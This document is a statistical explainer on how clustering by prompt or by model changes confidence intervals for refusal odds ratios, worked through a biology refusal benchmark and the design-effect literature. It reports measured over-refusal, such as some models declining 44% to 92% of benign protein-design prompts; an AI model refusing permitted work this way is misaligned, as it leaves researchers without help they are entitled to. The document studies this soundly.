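# Clustering by prompt or by model: confidence intervals for refusal odds ratios in language-model benchmarks

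## One odds ratio with two confidence intervals

A refusal benchmark measures how often language models decline to answer. Its makers write a fixed set of prompts, send each one to every model, usually several times, and count the refusals. They often want to compare groups of models, such as one company's with everyone else's, and to put a margin of error on the difference. The textbook margin of error assumes that responses are independent, but benchmark responses tend to resemble each other when they share a model, a prompt, or both. An analyst has to choose which of these resemblances to allow for, and the choice can change the margin of error a great deal.

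RefusalBench, a May 2026 benchmark of biology prompts, estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21.03 times as high for models from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, as for models from other companies. It reported two 95% confidence intervals for this odds ratio, both from the same data. Grouping the responses by prompt gave an interval of 14.58 to 30.34, and grouping them by model gave 5.70 to 77.55.

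### The benchmark and its regression

RefusalBench has 141 prompts, each a protein-design task of the kind a researcher might hand to an AI assistant. They come in 47 bundles of three. Within a bundle the task stays the same and only the biological target changes, so that one prompt is benign, one borderline and one dual-use, meaning that the work could serve harmful as well as legitimate ends. The authors call these levels risk tiers. The bundles cover eight task types, such as predicting a protein's structure or designing an enzyme. (An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *RefusalBench* (2025), tests whether models hold back an answer when the information in front of them is uncertain.)

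The panel of tested models has 19 members, and each was asked to answer every prompt five times. Six of the 13,395 calls timed out, leaving 13,389 responses. Three other language models judged most of the responses on a five-step scale from full compliance to outright refusal, and the authors used the majority label. One panel member, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, was added late and had only two judges, so the authors left it out of the comparison between companies. The remaining 18 models, which gave 12,684 responses, include four from Anthropic (three versions of Claude Opus and one Claude Sonnet).

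To these responses the authors fitted a regression with three ingredients:

log odds of refusal = constant + b × (1 for an Anthropic model, 0 for any other) + a term for the task type + a term for the risk tier

The coefficient b carries the comparison between Anthropic and the rest, and 21.03 is b in another form.

### Odds, odds ratios and the logarithm

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. For example, a model that refuses three prompts in four has odds of refusal of 3. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. On RefusalBench's benign prompts, Anthropic's models refused 43.8% of the time, which gives odds of 0.438/0.562, or 0.78. The other companies' models refused 12.9% of the time, which gives odds of 0.15. The odds ratio is about 5.3.

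Anthropic's models refused 3.4 times as often, which is less than the odds ratio of 5.3. Odds ratios and ratios of probabilities are close only when the event is rare. RefusalBench presents an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities when it describes Anthropic's models as 45.5 times more likely to refuse benign enzyme-design prompts than benign structure-prediction prompts. The refusal rates are 83.6% and 10.1%, so refusals were about eight times as frequent.

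Logistic regression, the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, models the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but its log odds can take any value, so the regression can add up terms for provider (the company whose service delivers the language model), task and tier without predicting an impossible probability. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient turns it into an odds ratio (Sidebotham and Jones, 2026, *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*). RefusalBench's odds ratio is 21.03, so its coefficient b must be about 3.046.

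The regression has only one coefficient for provider, so it assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every tier. But the odds ratio is 5.3 at the benign tier and about 68 at the borderline tier, where Anthropic's models refused 93.1% of the time and the others 16.5%. At the dual-use tier Anthropic's models refused everything, which makes the odds ratio infinite. Statisticians call this perfect separation. The published 21.03 is a compromise between these values. (A rough fit to the tier percentages alone, ignoring task type, gives about 22.) Because of the separation, the authors also ran the regression on the benign and borderline tiers only and got an odds ratio of 12.91, which they treat as more interpretable.

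### Standard errors and clusters

A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if someone collected the data again in the same way. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 independent prompts. The standard error of its 20% refusal rate is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8/100, or four percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 12% to 28%. If an analyst repeated this many times with new data, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

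Now suppose that the 100 responses came from only 20 prompts, with five responses each, and that the model always gave the same answer to a repeated prompt. The refusal rate is still 20%, but the repeats add no information, so the estimate is based on only 20 independent observations. Its standard error is 0.09, and the interval runs from about 2% to 38%. In this example, the responses to each prompt form a cluster, which is a group of responses that may resemble one another but that the analyst treats as independent of other groups.

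Real responses rarely copy each other exactly. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the correlation between two responses from the same cluster, which equals the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. In the example it is 1. If the variance were 1 between clusters and 99 within them, it would be 0.01. Small values can still matter when clusters are big. In a trial that assigns whole clusters to a treatment, an ICC of 0.01 multiplies the standard error by only 1.04 if each cluster has 10 members, but by about 3.3 if each has 1,000, according to a worked example in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*. RefusalBench's clusters are between these sizes, with 90 responses per prompt in the regression (18 models, five each) and 705 per model. The authors estimate the ICC for prompts at about 0.022.

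Accounting for clustering often changes the standard error but barely changes the estimate. Sidebotham and Jones simulated a trial with 3,065 patients at 12 hospitals, where both the death rate and the treatment effect varied by hospital. An ordinary logistic regression gave an odds ratio of 0.86, with an interval of 0.74 to 0.99. A model that accounted for the hospitals also gave 0.86, with an interval of 0.73 to 1.00. Ignoring the hospitals made the interval slightly too narrow, because the standard error was 0.07 instead of 0.08. The difference is much larger in RefusalBench.

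### Recovering the standard errors

For each version of the regression, the authors computed one confidence interval with prompts as the clusters and another with models as the clusters. The interval clustered by prompt uses a cluster-robust standard error, which allows for any degree of similarity between responses to the same prompt. The interval clustered by model uses generalised estimating equations, a related method for fitting regressions to clustered data.

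The standard errors are not reported, but they can be calculated from the intervals. Software computes the interval for an odds ratio on the log scale, where it is symmetrical, and then converts the two ends back. For a 95% interval, the difference between the logarithms of the two ends is therefore 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors.

For the prompt-clustered interval:

(log 30.34 − log 14.58) / 3.92 = (3.412 − 2.680) / 3.92 ≈ 0.187

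For the model-clustered interval:

(log 77.55 − log 5.70) / 3.92 = (4.351 − 1.740) / 3.92 ≈ 0.666

The same steps work for the two-tier regression. The table's last column lists the recovered values, which are approximate because the published interval endpoints are rounded.

| Tiers in the regression | Clusters | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Standard error of the log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
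| All three | 141 prompts | 21.03 | 14.58 to 30.34 | 0.187 |
| All three | 18 models | 21.03 | 5.70 to 77.55 | 0.666 |
| Benign and borderline | 94 prompts | 12.91 | 8.59 to 19.42 | 0.208 |
| Benign and borderline | 18 models | 12.91 | 3.43 to 48.64 | 0.677 |

The coefficient, 3.046, is 16.3 times the first standard error and 4.6 times the second. Under a normal distribution, those multiples correspond to p-values (the chance of so large a difference if the true odds ratio were 1) close to the reported 1.28 × 10⁻⁵⁹ and 4.76 × 10⁻⁶, which supports the recovered numbers. Both intervals therefore use the same multiplier, 1.96, and differ in width only because of their standard errors.

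With all three tiers, the model-clustered standard error is 3.6 times the prompt-clustered one. Statisticians usually compare variances, which are squared standard errors, and the ratio of variances is 12.7. The prompt-clustered interval would be as wide as the model-clustered one if the benchmark had about 11 prompts instead of 141. Without the dual-use tier, the ratios are a little smaller, about 3.3 for standard errors and 10.6 for variances.

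### The authors' account of the gap

RefusalBench attributes the wider interval to a smaller effective sample size. Whether a response comes from Anthropic depends only on the model, so this variable has the same value for all 705 responses from a model, and the precision of the comparison depends more on the number of models (18) than on the number of responses (12,684). The paper also fits a third regression, with separate random variation for models and for prompts, and finds about three times as much variation between models as between prompts. It calls the model-clustered interval "the honest answer to the unit-of-analysis question".

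They also conclude that the provider effect is robust to the choice of clusters. On these numbers, that holds for the effect's direction, since both intervals lie well above 1, but the range of plausible sizes depends on the clustering. Odds ratios of 8 and 60 both fall outside the prompt-clustered interval but inside the model-clustered one.

### What the odds ratio describes

The authors interpret 21.03 as a comparison of Anthropic's deployed service with those of other companies, and advise against reading it as a property of Claude's training. Anthropic's service may combine a trained model with filters that check requests or responses. One of their arguments is that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carry the same reason code, "safety policy". That adds little where a filter did the blocking, because the scoring rules automatically assign this code to responses that a content filter has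 stopped. Better evidence comes from the filtering on a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Anthropic's four models refused all 300 times, and every refusal came back as filtered content.

The paper also reports results for four other system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request), tested on 36 of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate varied by 5.6 percentage points across them and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 6.7, while Amazon's Nova Pro went from 0% to 86.7% under instructions to refuse when in doubt. The contrast with Nova Pro makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because a refusal rate already near 100% has little room to rise. The stronger evidence is that neither Claude model's rate fell when the instructions identified the user as a credentialed researcher.

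Other research is consistent with the authors' reading. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on biological research tasks and found that filters in the providers' interfaces triggered refusals most often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a system for a later model, Fable 5, in which small separate AI systems screen biology requests and pass those they flag to a less capable model. That doesn't establish how Anthropic screened the four models in RefusalBench, but it makes the authors' reading more plausible.

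The authors define refusal inconsistently, so it is unclear which responses the odds ratio of 21.03 counts as refusals. In their methods, they count direct refusals and non-responsive answers. In their results and on the benchmark's online leaderboard, *RefusalBench*, strict refusal means direct refusals plus indirect ones, which deflect or answer a different task. In a supplement, they write that the main analysis counted all three. They label the regression outcome simply "refusal". Indirect refusals make up only 1.1% of responses across the panel and non-responsive answers 1.3%, but both are unevenly spread. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini refused 31%, 42% or 46% of dual-use prompts, depending on the definition, whereas every Anthropic response at that tier was a direct refusal. Changing the definition would therefore affect the comparison group's refusal rate more than Anthropic's, which would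 change the odds ratio. It would not explain the difference between the two confidence intervals, because both are for the same estimate.

The rates also date from May 2026, so 21.03 is out of date as a guide to what Anthropic's service refuses today. Claude Opus 4.8, tested at the end of that month with two of the three judges replaced, refused 83% of the time on the leaderboard, against 91% for Opus 4.7. Newer Claude models have followed, and their refusals have not changed in a consistent direction. In September, a researcher's blog post, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), recorded Opus 5 answering a routine laboratory question that Opus 5.5 refused. Refusal rates can also change while a model's name stays the same. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that refusals by Google's Gemini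 3.1 Pro, a preview of which is in the RefusalBench panel, rose by almost 30% on SecureBio's own test within about three months.

The example still illustrates clustering just as well. The authors attribute the wider interval to a smaller effective sample when the models count as the clusters. This explains which interval is wider, but not why it is 3.6 times as wide rather than 2 or 10 times. The statistical literature on clustered data has formulas for how much a given grouping should widen or narrow an interval. We can compare these formulas with the published numbers to check whether the two intervals differ for the reasons that literature gives.

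## Deciding what is nested, what is crossed and what could have been different

The data behind RefusalBench's regression form a grid, with 141 prompts down the side and 18 models across the top. Each cell holds the five responses that one model gave to one prompt. One corner of the grid looks like this:

| | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 15 more models |
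|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle 1, benign prompt | 5 responses | 5 responses | 5 responses | … |
| Bundle 1, borderline prompt | 5 responses | 5 responses | 5 responses | … |
| Bundle 1, dual-use prompt | 5 responses | 5 responses | 5 responses | … |
| Bundle 2, benign prompt | 5 responses | 5 responses | 5 responses | … |
| 137 more prompts | … | … | … | … |

Small units are nested in larger ones when each small unit belongs to exactly one larger unit. Prompts are nested in bundles, and models are nested in providers. The 18 models come from 12 companies, eight of which have only one model in the panel. Two kinds of unit are crossed when every unit of one kind is paired with every unit of the other. Prompts are crossed with models, because every model answered every prompt. If each model had received its own set of prompts, the prompts would be nested in models, and nobody could tell whether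 a model refused often because it was strict or because its prompts were provocative.

Nesting makes it easier to choose how to cluster. Responses that share a prompt also share a bundle, so clustering by bundle allows for both kinds of similarity. For this reason, economists often use the largest clusters available, as long as enough of them remain. This rule doesn't help in a crossed design, where neither grouping contains the other. Clustering by prompt treats Opus 4.7's answers to two different prompts as independent, while clustering by model does the same for two models' answers to one prompt.

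### Where each predictor varies

A predictor varies within prompts if its value can differ among responses to the same prompt, and between prompts if all responses to a prompt share one value. The same distinction applies to models.

| Predictor | Prompts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Varies within prompts | Varies between models |
| Risk tier | Varies between prompts | Varies within models |
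| System prompt | Varies within prompts | Varies within models |

Of the 90 responses to each prompt, 20 come from Anthropic's models and 70 from other companies' models. A prompt that most models refuse raises the refusal rate in both groups, and much of its effect on the comparison cancels out. A model's strictness can't cancel out like this because all of its responses are in one group. If Opus 4.7 is unusually strict even for an Anthropic model, all of its extra refusals count toward Anthropic's rate.

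For risk tier, by contrast, models are crossed and prompts are nested. Every model answered 47 prompts at each tier, so a strict model raises the refusal rate at all three tiers, while an unusually provocative prompt affects only its own tier. Each bundle contains the same task at all three tiers, which helps by allowing tiers to be compared within a task.

The main run used the same two-sentence system prompt throughout. In a side experiment with four other system prompts, five models answered the same prompts under each one, so the quirks of both models and prompts can cancel when comparing system prompts.

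### What a repeat of the study would change

A confidence interval depends on an imagined repeat of the study, so the analyst has to decide what would differ in that repeat. The repeat could involve only new responses from the same models to the same prompts, or it could also involve new prompts or new models.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" of questions. The variance of a model's average score then comes from differences in difficulty between questions and from randomness in the model's answers to the same question. In Miller's example, answers are right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Difficulty then contributes 1/12 to the variance per question, and random answers contribute 1/6. Averaging five responses per question, as many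 as RefusalBench collected, cuts the contribution from random answers to 1/30, which lowers its share of the total from 67% to 29%. Only adding questions reduces the contribution of difficulty to the variance of the average score.

When comparing two models, Miller still treats the questions as a sample but treats the models as fixed. Other benchmarks do the same. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) sent the same 100 prompts in English and Somali to several models and measured how much more often each model refused in English. To calculate each model's interval, the researchers drew 100 prompt pairs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap, repeating this 10,000 times. This method fails when a model refused every prompt. It can only redraw prompts already in the set, so every redraw gives a refusal rate of 100% and the interval shrinks to a point. For those cases,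 the researchers used a different formula and reported an interval of 96% to 100%.

### The argument from psycholinguistics

Psychologists who study language argued about this decades earlier. In a typical experiment, every participant reads every word or sentence, so participants are crossed with items just as models are crossed with prompts. Researchers used to average over the items and test whether an effect was consistent across participants. A positive result supported conclusions about new participants reading the same items, but researchers drew conclusions about language in general. Herbert H. Clark named this error in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973).

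A factor is called fixed if the study's conclusions concern only the units tested. It is called random if the researcher considers those units a sample from a larger population and wants to generalise to it. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a 2014 paper on reasoning, uses test items as an example, because researchers rarely care only about the particular syllogisms they used. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) add that language materials almost have to be a sample, because nobody could list all possible sentences, and the same is true of protein-design prompts.

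Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments and found that tests allowing for variation among only participants or only items could, in extreme cases, give false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Tests that allowed for both were very conservative when items differed little or when the effect was similar for all participants.

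Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, objected to how researchers had applied Clark's critique. Experimenters often choose their items deliberately and match them across conditions, which removes much of the bias that worried Clark. RefusalBench's provider comparison is matched as closely as possible, since both groups of models answered identical prompts. But matching can't show that other prompts would produce the same gap. At the borderline tier, Anthropic's models refused prompts asking for bioinformatics scripts 35% of the time and all other prompts 100% of the time. Scripting accounts for five of the 47 borderline prompts. If it accounted for half, Anthropic's borderline refusal rate would be about 68% instead of 93%. Neither published interval allows for such a change, because both treat the benchmark's mix of tasks as fixed.

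Clark had to persuade psychologists to treat items as a sample, as they already did with participants. The habits are reversed in model evaluation, where Miller's framework treats the items as a sample and the models, which take the place of participants, as fixed. An analyst who wants to treat models as a sample therefore has to justify it.

### Sampling and assignment

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) base the decision on whether the population of interest contains clusters that are missing from the sample, and whether whole clusters, rather than individual units, received the treatment. If the answer to both is no, they advise against clustering, even if it would change the standard error. They consider the usual reason for clustering, that responses in a group are correlated, inadequate because responses can be correlated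 along many dimensions at once.

The economists illustrate this with a simulated population of ten million people in 100 clusters. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the other half, and a separate coin toss decides whether each person is treated. They sampled 1% of the people at random. The clustered standard error was more than ten times the ordinary one, and the data alone could not have shown which was right. The ordinary one was right because all 100 clusters were in the sample and would be in any repeat, so the differences between clusters added almost no uncertainty.

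*RefusalBench* relies partly on the kind of evidence that Abadie and colleagues reject. It cites the small correlation between responses to the same prompt to justify clustering by prompt, and the larger variation between models to justify clustering by model. These figures help to explain how much clustering changes the interval, but they aren't a basis for deciding whether to cluster. The paper's other argument, that provider varies only between models, is better because it concerns the design.

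The sampling reason for clustering by prompt clearly applies, because countless possible prompts are not in the benchmark. The assignment reason does not apply when comparing providers, since every prompt went to both groups, but it would apply when comparing risk tiers.

The sampling reason for clustering by model applies only if the reader cares about models outside the panel. The assignment reason applies only by analogy, because nobody assigned models to companies at random. It still matters for causal claims, such as the authors' interpretation of 21.03 as the effect of using Anthropic's service. To separate that effect from the peculiarities of individual models, one would want different models behind the same service, and the panel has only four behind Anthropic's.

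### Is the panel fixed or a sample?

The case for treating the panel of models as fixed is strongest when someone is choosing which model to use. The paper's example is a researcher who must choose among Claude, Mistral and Qwen to run an automated protein-design pipeline. If the choice is limited to models in the panel, no unseen model can affect it. The prompts are still a sample, because the researcher's own tasks will differ from the benchmark's.

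However, this buyer would find the per-model refusal rates more useful than the pooled odds ratio. Anthropic's average refusal rate on benign prompts was 43.8%, but Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of them and the other three models refused between 32% and 34%. A buyer who left Anthropic to avoid refusals and chose Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 would face a rate of 91.5%. Fixing the panel gives a narrow interval, but around an average across models rather than the rate of any model the buyer could choose.

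A claim about a provider in general is broader because it is meant to hold for models that were not tested. The result also depends heavily on which models are included. Based on the published per-model rates, Kimi K2.6 accounts for about 54% of the benign refusals in the comparison group. Without it, the group's rate would fall from 12.2% to 6.1%, and the benign-tier odds ratio would roughly double, from 5.6 to 12.1 (own calculation; the rates exclude non-responsive answers, so the starting values differ slightly from those given earlier). Removing any one of the 47 benign prompts would change the group's rate by at most about two percentage points.

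Neither the models nor the prompts were drawn at random. The study includes three successive versions of Opus to examine change over time, and its prompts were generated by fixed rules from templates and public databases. Miller describes the super-population of questions as hypothetical. An analyst who accepts a hypothetical population of prompts can't reject a population of models merely because it is hypothetical too.

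The population of models is harder to define. "Anthropic's models in general" might mean those on sale in May 2026 or every future release, and companies can change their refusal policies at any time. A model-clustered interval is therefore most believable for models similar to those in the panel, under similar policies.

### One dataset, two readers

The same data on the Opus versions can justify very different intervals. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 23 of the 141 prompts went from mostly answered to mostly refused, and none went the other way. Between 4.5 and 4.6, no prompt changed.

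Suppose a laboratory uses Opus 4.6 and is considering a switch to 4.7. Both models are fixed, and the prompts are a sample of the laboratory's future tasks. The share of prompts refused rose by 23/141, or 16.3 percentage points. Miller's method for paired comparisons takes the change on each prompt, here 1 for 23 prompts and 0 for the other 118, and calculates the standard error from those changes:

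√(0.163 × 0.837 / 140) ≈ 0.031

The 95% interval runs from about 10 to 22 points. The laboratory can be confident that refusals would increase noticeably.

Now suppose a policy analyst wants to know how much refusals tend to change when Anthropic releases a new Opus. For this question the releases are the sample, and the data contain only two changes, 0 and 16.3 points. Their average is 8.2, and its standard error, which for two numbers is half the difference between them, is also 8.2. With so few observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from about −95 to 112 points. This includes almost every possible change, since a refusal rate can't change by more than 100 points. The analyst needs more releases to narrow this interval, even though more prompts would be enough to narrow the laboratory's.

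The two intervals for the odds ratio of 21.03 differ in the same way. The prompt-clustered interval suits a reader who wants to compare these 18 models on new prompts, while the model-clustered interval suits one who regards the models as examples and wants to compare Anthropic's service with others.

Many readers will want to generalise to new prompts and new models together, but neither interval is designed for that. Psychologists faced the same problem when they began to run one test across participants and another across items. The blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* from Psychological Statistics recounts Clark's view that two separate tests don't solve the problem, even when both are significant. Each test leaves out a source of variation that the other includes.

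## Predicting how wide each interval should be

An analyst can predict roughly how much the widths of the two intervals should differ from the layout of the benchmark and an idea of how alike the responses are. The prediction uses the design effect, which is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all responses were independent. Clustering multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect. A design effect of 4 therefore doubles the width of the interval (on the log scale, for an odds ratio), and one below 1 narrows it.

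### The variance of an average

Suppose there are J clusters with m responses each. Every response has variance σ², and any two responses from the same cluster have correlation ρ, the intraclass correlation. The sum of the responses in one cluster then has a variance made up of m separate variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The overall average adds up J of these sums and divides by Jm, so its variance is σ²/(Jm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With independent responses it would be σ²/(Jm). The design effect is therefore

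1 + (m − 1)ρ

This formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish (1965). In the earlier example of 20 prompts with five identical answers each, m is 5 and ρ is 1, so the design effect is 5. The standard error rose by a factor of √5, from 0.04 to 0.09.

The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect. As each cluster grows, it approaches J/ρ, the number of clusters divided by the ICC. Twenty clusters with an ICC of 0.1 therefore have an effective sample size below 200, however many responses each cluster contains.

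Skinner (1985) proved in *Design Effects of Two-Stage Sampling* that the formula also holds in large samples for any smooth function of averages, such as a correlation or a regression coefficient, as long as ρ is the correlation of the right combination of variables. When clusters differ in size, the formula requires an m larger than their average size. For two clusters of 50 and 150 responses, Skinner's correction gives 125 instead of 100. The correction hardly matters in a benchmark where every model answers every prompt, because the clusters are almost equal in size.

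### From an average to a difference between groups

The precision of a difference between two groups also depends on how the groups are spread over the clusters, because a cluster's quirks largely cancel if it contains both groups. The economist Brent Moulton captured this with a second correlation. In the form given by Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, the design effect for a regression coefficient is approximately

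1 + ρₓρᵤ(m − 1)

Here ρᵤ is the within-cluster correlation of the errors (the part of each response that the regression doesn't explain), and ρₓ is the within-cluster correlation of the predictor. If the predictor is constant within each cluster, as provider is when responses are clustered by model, ρₓ is 1 and the formula reduces to Kish's.

Moulton's 1990 example was a regression of the earnings of 18,946 Americans on state-level predictors for 49 states. The errors had a correlation of only 0.032 within states, but the average state contributed 387 people. The design effect was 1 + 0.032 × 386, or about 13.4, so the correct standard errors were about 3.7 times the ordinary ones.

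Moulton's formula assumes that every pair of errors in a cluster is equally correlated. This is false for a benchmark with repeated answers, because a model's answers to the same prompt will usually be more alike than its answers to different prompts. The prediction for providers still holds, though. Montes-Rojas (2016), in *An equicorrelation Moulton factor in the presence of arbitrary intra-cluster correlation*, proved that when predictors are constant within clusters, the formula gives the right variance for any pattern of correlation within the clusters, as long as it uses the average correlation over all pairs.

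When every cluster contains the same mix of the two groups, one might expect ρₓ to be zero, but it is slightly negative. Take a cluster of four responses, two from each group. For any one of them, two of the other three belong to the opposite group. Of the six possible pairs, two match and four don't, which gives a correlation of (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. For a cluster of m responses, the general value is −1/(m − 1), and Moulton's formula becomes

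1 − [1/(m − 1)] × ρ × (m − 1) = 1 − ρ

The design effect is now below 1, so the independence standard error is too large. It includes variation between clusters, which affects both groups equally and so cancels in the comparison. A paired experiment gains precision in the same way, with each pair as a cluster of two.

### One formula for both extremes

Both cases occur in medical trials that recruit patients at several hospitals. Sometimes each hospital treats patients in both arms of the trial, and sometimes whole hospitals are assigned to one arm. To explain why clustering reduces precision in some trials and increases it in others, Vierron and Giraudeau, in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, modelled a patient's outcome as the sum of a group effect, a centre effect and individual noise.

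Let n₁ and n₂ be the total sizes of the two groups, and m₁ⱼ and m₂ⱼ the numbers of their members in centre j. The centre effects have variance ρσ² and the individual noise has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The difference between the two group averages then has variance

(1 − ρ)σ² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) + ρσ² × Σ(m₁ⱼ/n₁ − m₂ⱼ/n₂)²

The first part is individual noise. In the second part, each centre counts according to how unevenly it serves the groups. A centre with a tenth of group 1 and a tenth of group 2 contributes nothing. Dividing by the variance under independence, σ² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂), gives the design effect:

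1 + (S − 1)ρ, where S = [n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)] × Σ(m₁ⱼ/n₁ − m₂ⱼ/n₂)²

If every centre has the same mix of groups, S is 0 and the design effect is 1 − ρ. If every centre belongs to one group and all centres have m patients, S is m and the design effect is Kish's 1 + (m − 1)ρ, even if the groups differ in size. For example, comparing four models with 14 is less precise than comparing nine with nine, but clustering by model multiplies both standard errors by the same factor if ρ is the same.

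Vierron and Giraudeau illustrate the formula with three hypothetical studies at ten centres of unequal size. In each study, a quarter of the patients belong to group 1 and ρ is 0.10. The studies differ only in how the group 1 patients are distributed across the centres. The last column is the square root of the design effect.

| Share of group 1 in each centre | S | Design effect | Standard error multiplied by |
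|---|---|---|---|
| Between 20% and 29% | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Between 7% and 63% | 5.79 | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| Either 0% or 100% | 33.77 | 4.28 | 2.07 |

The correlation is the same in all three rows, so knowing that responses in a cluster resemble each other isn't enough to tell whether clustering will widen or narrow an interval.

The short formula leaves out a small correction that matters when there are few centres. Vierron and Giraudeau simulated studies of 100 to 500 patients at 5 to 100 centres, with four ways of distributing the groups and an ICC of 0.01 or 0.10. The short formula was always slightly too low, by just under 8% at most with five centres and by about 5% or less with ten or more. An error of 5% in the design effect changes the standard error by only about 2.5%, so the formula is accurate enough for a panel of 18 models. The simulations only compare the short formula with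 the exact one under the same assumptions, so they don't test either formula on yes-or-no outcomes or when the difference between the groups varies from centre to centre.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

These formulas come from models for continuous outcomes, but refusal is binary. Neuhaus and Segal showed in 1993 that the formulas also hold approximately for regressions with binary outcomes, where the design effect again depends on the within-cluster correlations of the response and of the predictor.

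A simulation by Gregorich (2014), in *Power Analysis for Logistic Regression Models Fit to Clustered Data*, provides a numerical check. He generated 500 datasets, each with 100 clusters of 50 yes-or-no outcomes. One predictor varied freely within clusters, and the other had a single value in each cluster. The correlation between outcomes in the same cluster was 0.348. The predicted design effects are therefore 1 − 0.348 = 0.65 for the first predictor and 1 + 49 × 0.348 = 18.1 for the second.

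If all 5,000 outcomes were independent, the standard error of either coefficient would be about 0.029 (own calculation, from the share of positive outcomes). Multiplying this by the square root of each coefficient's design effect gives predicted standard errors of 0.023 and 0.12. Across the simulated datasets, the standard deviations of the estimates were 0.024 and 0.128, so one coefficient was estimated about five times as precisely as the other from the same outcomes.

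(The first predictor in this simulation was not exactly balanced within clusters. It still gained precision because the regression took the correlation into account, which makes it rely on comparisons within clusters. A benchmark where every model answers every prompt is balanced by design, so even a simple difference in refusal rates gets the gain.)

Binary data have two kinds of ICC, and the formulas need the plain correlation between the zeros and ones. The other kind comes from a mixed model, a regression with a separate random term for each cluster, and describes variation in the log odds. In Gregorich's simulation, the plain correlation was 0.348 and the mixed-model ICC was 0.493. When he used the mixed-model ICC in the formulas, they predicted a 94% chance of detecting the effect of the cluster-level predictor, but the simulated chance was 76%. An analyst who puts an ICC from a published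 mixed model into Kish's formula will usually overestimate the effect of clustering on a cluster-level predictor.

### When the difference varies between clusters

All the formulas so far assume that the difference between the groups is the same in every cluster. For a provider comparison clustered by prompt, this means that switching from one company's models to another's changes the chance of refusal equally on every prompt. That is unlikely in practice, because one company's models may refuse far more often than another's on enzyme design but no more often on scripting.

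The extra variance is simple to derive if each of J clusters has m responses and a share q of them belongs to group 1. Let the true difference vary between clusters with variance τ². Within one cluster, the difference between the two group averages has three parts: the average effect, the cluster's own departure from it, and noise. The cluster's general level drops out because it raises both averages. The noise comes from mq responses in one group and m(1 − q) in the other, so its variance is

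(1 − ρ)σ² × [1/(mq) + 1/(m(1 − q))] = (1 − ρ)σ² / [mq(1 − q)]

The overall estimate is the average of J such differences, and its variance is

{τ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / [mq(1 − q)]} / J

If all responses were independent, it would be σ² / [Jmq(1 − q)]. Dividing the first variance by the second gives

design effect ≈ (1 − ρ) + mq(1 − q)τ²/σ²

The result is approximate because variation in the effect also changes σ² and ρ a little. If the effect does not vary, the formula gives 1 − ρ, as before. Otherwise, the second term grows in proportion to cluster size, so modest variation can outweigh the gain from balance when clusters are large.

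The same term explains a simulation described earlier, in which Abadie and colleagues made a treatment raise the outcome in half the clusters and lower it in the other half. Both of Moulton's correlations were about 0.001 there, and with about 1,000 people per cluster his formula predicts a design effect of almost exactly 1. Yet the paper's figures imply that the clustered standard error was 25 times the ordinary one in a single dataset and about 7 times over repeated draws. With m about 1,000, q one half, τ² 1 and σ² about 1.5, the formula with effect variation gives a design effect of about 168, which makes the clustered standard error 13 times the ordinary one (own calculation). The paper's figures support the order of magnitude of this result but not its exact value.

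Abadie and colleagues also gave a general rule for treatments that vary freely inside clusters. Clustering is needed only when the population contains clusters that the sample lacks and the effect differs between clusters. Prompts clearly meet the first condition, so whether the provider interval needs to be wider depends on how much the effect varies between prompts.

Adding a separate constant for each cluster to the regression doesn't remove the problem. With prompts as clusters, the constants absorb differences in level between prompts and make the average error in each prompt zero, but the difference between providers can still vary from prompt to prompt.

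In the 2022 version of the paper, Abadie and colleagues used data on 2.6 million people in the American census to estimate how much more people with some college education earned. College attendance varies within every state, but clustering by state still raised the standard error from 0.0012 to 0.0269. With about 50,000 people per state, mq(1 − q) is so large that even small differences between states in the benefit of college cause an increase of this size. Abadie and colleagues considered 0.0269 far too large because the data covered every state, and their own method gave 0.0035. Their correction does little when the sample contains only a small fraction of all clusters, as with prompts.

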